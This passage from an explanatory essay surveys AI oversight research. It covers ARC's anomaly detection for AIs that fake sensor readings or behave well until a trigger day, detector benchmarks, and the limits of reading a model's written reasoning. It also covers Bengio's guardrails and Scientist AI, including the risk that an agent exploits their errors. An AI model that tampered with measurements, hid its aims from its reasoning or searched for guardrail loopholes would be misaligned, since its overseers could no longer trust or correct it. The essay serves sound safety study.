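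An alarm also has to come in time for developers to respond. Normally they would shut the system down and retrain it on the case that triggered it. ARC admits that this may not be enough where even a brief shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or where people can't judge the flagged action well enough to correct it.

### A new medicine

The new defence in the table suggests a general objection, which a commenter called Vaniver raised soon after the proposal appeared. People want powerful AI largely to do things that have never been done. Suppose an AI designs a drug for a cancer that nobody has survived. If the drug works, the patient stays healthy for a reason that appears in none of the trusted cases, and the test may flag the cure as it would flag a fraud.

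Christiano replied that people want the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason, but they don't want the patient to remain healthy for the normal reason. The drug acts on the tumour, which makes the patient healthy, and the camera then shows a healthy person. The way the drug makes the patient healthy may be entirely new, but the camera should record the healthy patient in the usual way.

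To apply this, the test has to find the right place in the chain, and one camera isn't enough for that. ARC suggests using two sensors that normally agree for the same reason, such as the vault's camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody tried to steal the diamond or a new defence stopped the thief, both sensors report a diamond because it is there. If a thief fakes both readings, they still agree, but not because of the diamond. The test would look for the point where the causal histories of the two readings normally meet, and check whether they still meet there.

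People could check the patient with both a camera and a blood test. A drug that cured the cancer would improve both results by making the patient healthy. A drug that only made a dying patient look cheerful would have to improve the blood test result in some separate way. Using both tests is attractive because people would only have to find several signs that normally depend on health, rather than define health itself. But a new drug could also change the blood directly, so a cured patient might get an odd result for a harmless reason.

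Christiano was more confident that this was the right research problem than that this remedy would work. ARC had mostly put the remedy aside until it better understood what an explanation is. Christiano added that an AI can do superhuman things without the remedy, as long as the last part of the chain stays normal. For a deceptive AI, he said, it may be enough to flag new situations and have people examine them closely.

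Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, worried that the alarm might not go off when it should. The explanation describes the network's computation, and what that computation tracks may only resemble a diamond. If it tracked some alien idea of a lasting object, a thief might satisfy that idea while taking the diamond, and the explanation would still apply. Christiano didn't think this could happen, and asked for a concrete example. His test passes a case only if every explanation that covers the trusted cases also covers the new one, so a single explanation that didn't cover it would be enough to raise an alarm. Neither of them can prove his point until someone defines "explanation".

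### Whether anyone can find the explanations

David Matolcsi worked on this research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical that it would succeed. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) describes a plan to train the explanation alongside the model, in a mathematical language that ARC would have to invent. No human could understand the explanations, but a computer could still use them to detect anomalies or estimate the chance of rare failures.

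Matolcsi's main doubt concerns facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually go together in its training data. An explanation has to include this as a brute fact, since the alternative is to explain American history. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it will never mention the check for day 50, and the method is useless. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could decide which brute facts to allow.

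He also points out that aims are hard to keep out of explanations. He expects to find food in a shop tomorrow because the staff are competent and their job is to fill the shelves, and he doesn't need to know where they buy it. A similar explanation, that the vault's AI is competent and tries to make the camera show a diamond, would be equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the camera. A useful explanation has to include enough about how the AI gets its result to tell these two apart.

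ARC replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that it no longer expects to leave any fact about a pure computation unexplained. For example, if a chess program wins less often after it loses its queen, ARC wants to predict how much less by analysing the program, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games. Only facts about the outside world may count as brute facts, and the method should use simple ones where possible, such as "Obama follows Barack". The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for something simpler that explains it. However, ARC agrees that if an AI builds another AI to do its work, nothing guarantees that the new one will have good aims.

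Since Christiano's return as executive director, ARC has described its research as producing "formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior". In *returning to arc*, he explains that ARC wants to use such explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and then to train against predicted bad behavior. For instance, if people knew why a model was accurate in training, they could predict that it would stop being accurate once it believed training was over.

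The plan depends on two assumptions. The first, which Christiano thinks very likely, is that every regular pattern in a computation has a good explanation. The second, which he thinks is less likely than not, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network that shows the pattern. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent, and expects that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC can't yet fully explain even very simple networks, so nobody could use mechanistic anomaly detection in its full form to check an AI's plans today.

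### Experiments with simpler detectors

Researchers have tried cruder versions that need no explanations. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of texts in which several measurements indicate whether something happened. In some cases, all the measurements indicate that it happened when it didn't. The researchers trained detectors on cases where they knew the measurements were right, then tested whether the detectors could identify the cases where they were wrong. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the sets but did not score perfectly.

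EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later ran a series of tests using the "quirky" models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. The detector is built using only Alice's cases and has to flag when the model is answering as it does for Bob. In the original tests the average AUROC was 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing, but EleutherAI realised that a detector could score this well just by detecting Bob's name. The researchers then used many different names and tested the detectors with names that were new to the detectors. The best detector that relied only on trusted cases now averaged 0.87.

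Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended this to a second model. They built their detectors from easy questions and tested them on hard ones. A typical detector records the average activations, *μ*, in the trusted cases and how they vary, *Σ*. It then gives the activations *x* in a new case the score

√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)),

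known as the Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance from the average, with more weight on directions in which trusted cases hardly vary.

| AUROC | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector that saw only trusted cases, average over tasks | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Best detector that also saw unlabelled test cases, average over tasks | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Addition, average over detectors | 0.86 | 0.93 |
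| Squaring numbers, average over detectors | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Size of cities' populations, average over detectors | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative, average over detectors | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, but on the other tasks with Llama, many did about as well as guessing. On some of these tasks, Llama had barely learned to treat Bob differently, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also failed on populations and on positive and negative texts, where Llama had learned the difference. The population test was unusually hard, because nearly all the right answers changed from "true" on the easy questions to "false" on the difficult ones. This was unintentional, but a detector in real use would have to handle similar changes.

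Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that both the detectors and the tests need to improve before anyone relies on the methods when more is at stake. Their results don't refute ARC's proposal, because their detectors look for unusual activations rather than for a failed explanation. We also can't learn much about deception from these results, because Bob's mistakes come from a bad rule, not an attempt to mislead.

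A detector with a high score can also raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions and flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, it will catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 50,000 harmless ones. People would have to review more than 500 false alarms for every dangerous action caught, and someone in a hurry would soon start approving flagged actions without checking them.

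### Reading what the model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so people can learn about their aims more directly. If the patient AI writes, "It is only day 40, so I should keep behaving well," anyone can see what is wrong with the AI without a reporter, a set of trusted cases or a theory of explanation. Activation oracles often add little to what people can learn by reading this reasoning.

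An AI's written reasoning can show that it has a bad aim long before any action has a bad consequence, which the questions about near effects couldn't do. It can also make an anomaly detector more useful, because a person or another AI could read the reasoning behind each of the 50,000 false alarms and quickly dismiss most of them. If the reasoning is about an unfamiliar file format, for example, the format probably caused the alarm.

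A model's written reasoning is another of its outputs, much like the video in the SmartVault. A model can do part of its work without writing it down, and the reasons behind the network's internal planning may never appear in the text. If developers penalise bad reasoning in the text, the result may be a model with better aims or one whose aims don't appear there. Both would get the same rating, just as a safe diamond and a false image of one did.

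If an AI writes that it is waiting for a chance to take over, that is a strong reason not to use it, whatever it answers about the next few days. If it writes nothing of the kind, it may still have such a plan that doesn't appear in the text. So the company with the database would still have to ask who will be able to shut the AI down in two years, and keep the power to do so until it has good reason to trust the answer.

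## Asking only how likely an action is to cause harm

The company with the database could rephrase its question about shutting the AI down as "If we give this AI the security system, how likely is it that nobody will be able to shut the AI down in two years?" and refuse if the probability is too high. This works for any harm that people can name, so they could try to replace their whole list of questions with the single question of how likely an action is to cause a specified harm. A check that blocks an action when the predicted probability of harm is too high is called a guardrail.

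People using a guardrail choose a harm and a limit on how likely an action may be to cause it. A computer can then compare the probability of harm with that limit for thousands of actions an hour. People don't have to rate the outcome of each action or interpret a set of answers about it.

The idea of using a powerful AI only to answer questions is older than the SmartVault. Researchers call such an AI an oracle, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed how to control and use one in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe that line of work as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that is already fully formed. They would rather train the AI inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop any preferences about the world. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de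 Montréal, has worked on this approach with several groups of colleagues since 2024.

### Three theories about a valve

Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and the harm in question is an explosion. The evidence so far leaves three theories about the state of the plant. Each has a weight, which is its probability given the evidence, and each implies a different probability of an explosion.

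| Theory | Weight | Probability of an explosion if the theory is true | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve and pipes are sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The valve sometimes sticks | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| The pressure gauge is broken and the pipe is about to burst | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The products add up to 0.0144, so the average probability of an explosion is 1.44 per cent. If the plant's limit is 2 per cent, the valve opens. But only one of the theories is true, and if it is the third, the chance of an explosion is 90 per cent.

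*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of the risk is like taking a vote, which goes wrong if the right member is in the minority. If the committee instead uses the estimate of its most worried member, the true risk cannot be higher than that estimate.

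Real theories are not all equally plausible, though, and somebody can nearly always invent one under which an action would be disastrous. A guardrail that blocked an action whenever any theory predicted disaster would block almost everything. The compromise is to drop the theories with very little weight and take the highest estimate among the rest.

| Estimate used | Probability of an explosion | With a 2 per cent limit |
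|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 0.0144 | Open the valve |
| Highest among theories with a weight of at least 0.05 | 0.05 | Refuse |
| Highest among all theories | 0.9 | Refuse |

The average is reasonable because, if the weights are right and the plant faces many separate choices like this one, about 1.44 per cent of them will end in an explosion. The argument for the cautious estimate is that people may have little reason to trust the exact weights, and may not survive long enough for the average to matter.

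### How much caution the guarantee needs

The 2024 paper proves two results about cautious estimates. Write τ for a theory, *D* for the data so far, *x* for the action and its circumstances, and *H* for the harm. The weight of a theory follows from Bayes' rule:

*P*(τ | *D*) is proportional to *P*(τ) × *P*(*D* | τ),

where *P*(τ) is the theory's prior, the weight it had before any data came in. Both results assume that the true theory, τ\*, is on the list of candidates and has a prior above zero.

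The simpler result also assumes that the candidates all differ in what they predict, and that the observations are independent draws from the same source. The weight of the true theory then approaches 1 as data accumulate. The guardrail picks the theory τ′ for which *P*(τ | *D*) × *P*(*H* | *x*, τ, *D*) is largest. Once there are enough data,

*P*(*H* | *x*, τ\*, *D*) ≤ *P*(*H* | *x*, τ′, *D*),

so the true risk is no higher than the risk according to τ′. For the valve, the broken gauge has the largest product, 0.009, and the estimate is therefore 0.9. The result doesn't say how much data is enough. Its assumption about the data is also unrealistic for an AI that acts, since what it sees next depends on what it has just done.

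The other result does not make that assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate among the theories it keeps. With *α* = 0.05, it keeps the sticking-valve theory, because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, and drops the broken-gauge theory, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1.

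If *α* is smaller than *δ* × *P*(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true risk will not exceed this estimate, however long the AI runs. This is because evidence seldom counts heavily against the truth. The true theory may lose weight for a while through bad luck, but the chance that its weight ever falls below a twentieth of its prior is at most one in twenty. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If its price had more than a one in twenty chance of rising twentyfold, people could expect to profit by buying it and waiting.

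People have to set *α* without knowing the prior weight of the true theory. To drop the broken gauge, the plant needs an *α* above 0.01. For a 95 per cent guarantee, *δ* is 0.05, so the true theory must have started with a weight of more than 0.2. Someone who began with thousands of candidates could hardly claim that. If the true theory started at 1 in 1,000, *α* would have to be below 0.00005, the broken gauge would be back on the list, and the estimate would be 0.9 again. The middle row of the table is a reasonable compromise, but it carries no guarantee unless people can defend the assumption that the true theory started with a high weight.

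### When the record of harm is false

The cautious estimate also offers a way to deal with tampering. Suppose a guardrail learns about harm from a log of past accidents. One theory predicts whether an accident happens, and another predicts whether the log shows one. As long as the log is accurate, the two make the same predictions, so more data can't change their relative weights. The direct translator and the human simulator are tied in much the same way.

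Suppose an AI proposes an action that would cause an accident and erase it from the log. If the two theories have equal weight and no others matter, the average probability of harm is about 0.5. It would be far lower if the theory about the log had started with most of the weight. The highest estimate is close to 1 in both cases, provided that *α* is small enough for the guardrail to keep both theories. Using the highest estimate therefore doesn't require anyone to work out which theory is right or train the AI to prefer it.

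Bengio and colleagues claim only that taking the highest estimate could help an AI avoid the first case of tampering, and only if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful. Once the log misses an accident, the data favour the theory about the log, and the weight of the theory about real harm may fall sharply. The theory about real harm must also be among the candidates. If the AI has no good counterpart to the human idea of an accident, taking the highest estimate won't supply one.

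### A slot machine that explodes

The 2024 paper tests these guardrails in a small game. A slot machine has ten levers, and each lever has some combination of ten features. A hidden list determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible theories about the machine. A player gets up to 25 pulls and learns about the hidden list from each payout. If a payout exceeds a certain size, the machine explodes and the game ends. The most profitable levers are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

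The results, from 10,000 games at each setting, depended heavily on *α*. With *α* close to 0, the guardrail refused almost every lever, so there were few explosions and very little reward. With *α* close to 1, it considered little more than the most likely theory and seldom refused, so explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed roughly like a guardrail that used the average, and sometimes did worse, with both more explosions and less reward. For levers with a true 50 per cent chance of an explosion, a guardrail with a large *α* usually underestimated the danger.

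Every theory in the game starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires an *α* below about 0.00005. At that level, the guardrail allows almost no actions. Bengio and colleagues therefore list excessive caution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions might help.

Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10 per cent per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

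The game is also unusually easy for a guardrail, since a computer can list every theory and calculate its weight. For a real plant or company, the guardrail would have to estimate the weights with a neural network and search for a theory that is both plausible and alarming. An agent could then learn to exploit errors in the estimates, and the 2024 paper raises the question of how to prevent this. A reporter faces the same problem when a search selects the plans that the reporter misses.

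### An AI that has no stake in its answers

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the predictor for such a guardrail as a separate AI, called Scientist AI. One part of it would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. When another AI, trained to act, proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause various harms. The system would then allow or block the action depending on how much risk people accept.

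The proposal depends on giving Scientist AI no goals. Bengio and colleagues compare an AI trained with rewards to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can take the fish once it is grown. They think training an AI to imitate people is no safer, because people have goals and sometimes lie to reach them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes how training might avoid both problems. Before training, a program rewrites the data to separate facts from people's claims. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. If a guard writes "The diamond is safe", the AI learns as a fact only that the guard wrote this. "The diamond is safe" is a separate statement with an unknown truth value, and the AI has to estimate its probability as part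 of explaining why the guard wrote it. People can then ask separately whether the diamond is safe and whether a guard would say so, and the answers can differ.

Training also must not depend on how the AI's answers affect the world. It uses a fixed set of data, and nobody may reward the AI or choose between versions of it based on what happened after people used its answers. Later events can be used only as data for a new round of training. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor trained this way "disinterested".

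Even a disinterested predictor sometimes has to forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose savers will read its forecast of whether a bank will fail. If it publishes 5 per cent, they stay calm and the chance of failure is 5 per cent, but if it publishes 90 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90 per cent. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the predictor could honestly give either. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to ordinary program code around the predictor, with rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer that leads to less harm.

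### Measuring harm against silence

The guardrail in the 2026 paper treats giving an answer as an action too. It compares the probability of harm if the system gives the answer, *p*, with the probability if it gives none, *p*₀, and withholds the answer if

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

reaches a fixed limit. Each term is the logarithm of the odds of harm. The comparison means that the guardrail doesn't block a harmless answer just because the world is already dangerous.

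Using log-odds makes the guardrail more sensitive to an increase in a small risk than to an equal increase in a moderate one. An answer that raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent increases the log-odds by 0.69, while one that raises it from 40 to 41 per cent increases them by only 0.04. The guardrail is therefore much more likely to let the second answer through, even though it adds ten times as much probability of harm. That may be sensible for rare catastrophes, where a doubling of the risk is alarming, but less so in the middle of a war, when the risk is already high.

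The rule also assumes that saying nothing is safe, but silence could kill people if someone asks whether a storm is coming. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis, and that an agent behind a guardrail needs a safe default for when the guardrail blocks its action.

This version also goes back to the average. The predictor is meant to estimate the probability of harm across all theories, and people allow for error by setting a low limit. For the valve, the average is 0.0144. If the risk with the valve shut is 0.001, opening it multiplies the odds of an explosion by about 15, so a strict limit would still block it. But the 2024 guarantee depends on taking the highest estimate, so it doesn't apply to the 2026 rule.

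Small increases can add up, as they did with the slot machine. If each answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a catastrophe, 1,000 answers raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 69 per cent. The 2026 paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole period of use. It separately assumes that a perfectly honest predictor, with its guardrail, would stay within this limit.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

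The predictor will still make some errors when training stops. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than the second limit. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The harms they consider require many wrong answers that fit together, and very few of the predictors with a similar amount of error would make exactly those mistakes. Training does not directly favor those few, because it never rewards an answer for what it causes.

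They express this as a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Before training, a network's settings are random. If a great many such networks are sorted into groups with about the same error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most by which training can multiply the share within a group. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If *C* is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

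The proof takes a few lines and, as the paper acknowledges, is only algebra once a suitable *C* exists. The important question is whether *R* and *C* are small, and nobody can compute either directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors and might find so many that *R* can't be small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

To show how small *R* might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrong safety judgements for each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and they don't assume independence in the theorem.

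The share depends almost entirely on whether the mistakes are independent. A predictor that has learned to judge how users are doing from what they say about themselves would approve every reply to a user who is getting worse but says she feels fine. If one predictor in 100 had learned to do this, the share could be 1 in 100, because a single bad rule would produce all 10,000 mistakes. A human simulator is this kind of predictor. It needs no goal to make mistakes that fit together very well.

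Bengio and colleagues expect systematic misunderstandings like this to conflict with other evidence, such as measurements or contradictory statements, and so to raise the predictor's error. That seems plausible for users whose medical records contradict what they say, but less convincing where hardly anything in the data would reveal the mistake.

### Whether the impossibility results apply

Friedl and colleagues write that their results apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI as well as to agents. The 2026 safety argument appears to conflict with their paper, though Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both.

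They are right that having no goals is not enough. But their theorems concern training that rewards an AI for agreeing with an evaluator, and the theorem about perfect feedback also requires that training not favor one equally capable AI over another. No evaluator grades Scientist AI's answers. Its training objective is supposed to have exactly one best solution, the honest probabilities, so a human simulator that gave different probabilities would score worse.

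This answers the theorem for a predictor that has reached the best solution. A real predictor won't reach it, and training could then fail to favor an honest predictor over a dishonest one with the same error. The theorem shows only that such training may produce the dishonest one, which is compatible with Bengio and colleagues' argument that it probably won't.

It is also unclear what the honest probabilities would be about. In the hard cases, nobody tells the AI whether "The diamond is safe" is true, so the statement has to get its meaning from how it fits with measurements, paraphrases, translations and everything it would imply or contradict. Bengio and colleagues assume that enough varied data will fix the meaning, and say that people should test this in any real system. One test would be to ask about the same claim in many wordings, both as a fact and as something people say, and check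 whether the answers make sense together.

The reply on latent knowledge relies on a second component, the Explainer. Before the predictor answers a hard question, the Explainer can propose plain-language statements that might bear on it, such as "There is a screen in front of the camera". The predictor gives each statement a probability and uses these to work out its answer. Training penalises explanations that sound good but don't support the answer, because they make the probabilities inconsistent with each other. People can also read the explanations.

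Bengio and colleagues say that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network may hold knowledge that it can't express in statements. They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution, because hidden knowledge does damage only if it leads to false estimates of harm. The bound is meant to show that a damaging pattern of such estimates is unlikely.

This is an advantage of asking only about harm. The predictor doesn't have to report facts about transistors if its estimate of the harm is right. But when the camera shows a perfect picture, people still have to elicit latent knowledge about one question to get that estimate right, and their confidence that they have done so depends on *R* and *C*.

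No experiment in the work described here has yet tested this part of the argument. The slot-machine experiment tested only the earlier bounds. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the program that separates facts from claims, but no finished algorithm, and it reports no trained predictor. It suggests a first step that needs few resources, which is to train an existing language model further on data rewritten in this way and see whether it becomes more honest.

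### What an honest guardrail would let through

The 2026 argument covers only harm caused by a misaligned predictor. It leaves out honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, unless they happen to form a dangerous pattern. An honest guardrail would therefore approve the water-pipe lining with the undiscovered poison. Under the argument, safety is relative to what the data support, and the data may be insufficient to reveal a hazard.

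This approach also doesn't address people who misuse an honest predictor. An attacker could use accurate forecasts to choose an attack on a power station that is likely to succeed, and he could remove the guardrail if he controlled the system. Questions designed to confuse the predictor, agents built around it, and predictors that influence each other also need further work.

Somebody also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the designers and call it a very difficult question. They add that a definition that could withstand a powerful search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think an imperfect definition will do, because it affects only what the guardrail blocks and doesn't give the predictor a goal. That is a good reason to think a bad definition won't corrupt the predictor. It is less reassuring about the agent whose actions the guardrail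 checks, because that agent may be searching for profitable actions that the definition doesn't cover.

Asking only one question doesn't make this choice easier. The specified harm can be a long list joined by "or", such as somebody dying, the company losing its records, or nobody being able to shut the AI down. The 2026 paper's examples include an AI copying itself to an outside server, and a single actor gaining more than a set amount of money, computing power or political influence. The second example would cover an AI that looked after a town while taking over every bank and power station elsewhere. Neither would cover an AI that sent copies of a company's records to a competitor, so somebody would have to think of adding that to the list.

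People could instead use a broad term, such as "serious harm", and have the predictor account for several possible meanings. The vagueness can then protect people from harms that nobody listed. Suppose an action would certainly make everyone's private letters public, and the predictor assigns a 20 per cent probability to "serious harm" including this. It would put the probability of serious harm at 20 per cent or more, and a 2 per cent limit would block the action.

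But the same limit would block an action whose result is known for certain if there is more than a 2 per cent chance that the result counts as serious harm. It might block closing an unprofitable shop, since somebody would lose a job. To allow actions like this, people would have to define "serious harm" more precisely or raise the limit, and either change could also allow the letters. No reading of the term is likely to include a slow change in what people want if they would never describe that change as harm.

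A person who asks several narrow questions about a town may also notice something she didn't ask about, such as the answers mentioning far fewer children than last year. A guardrail that compares one number with a limit can't detect changes like this, and if it approves thousands of actions an hour, no person will be reviewing them either.
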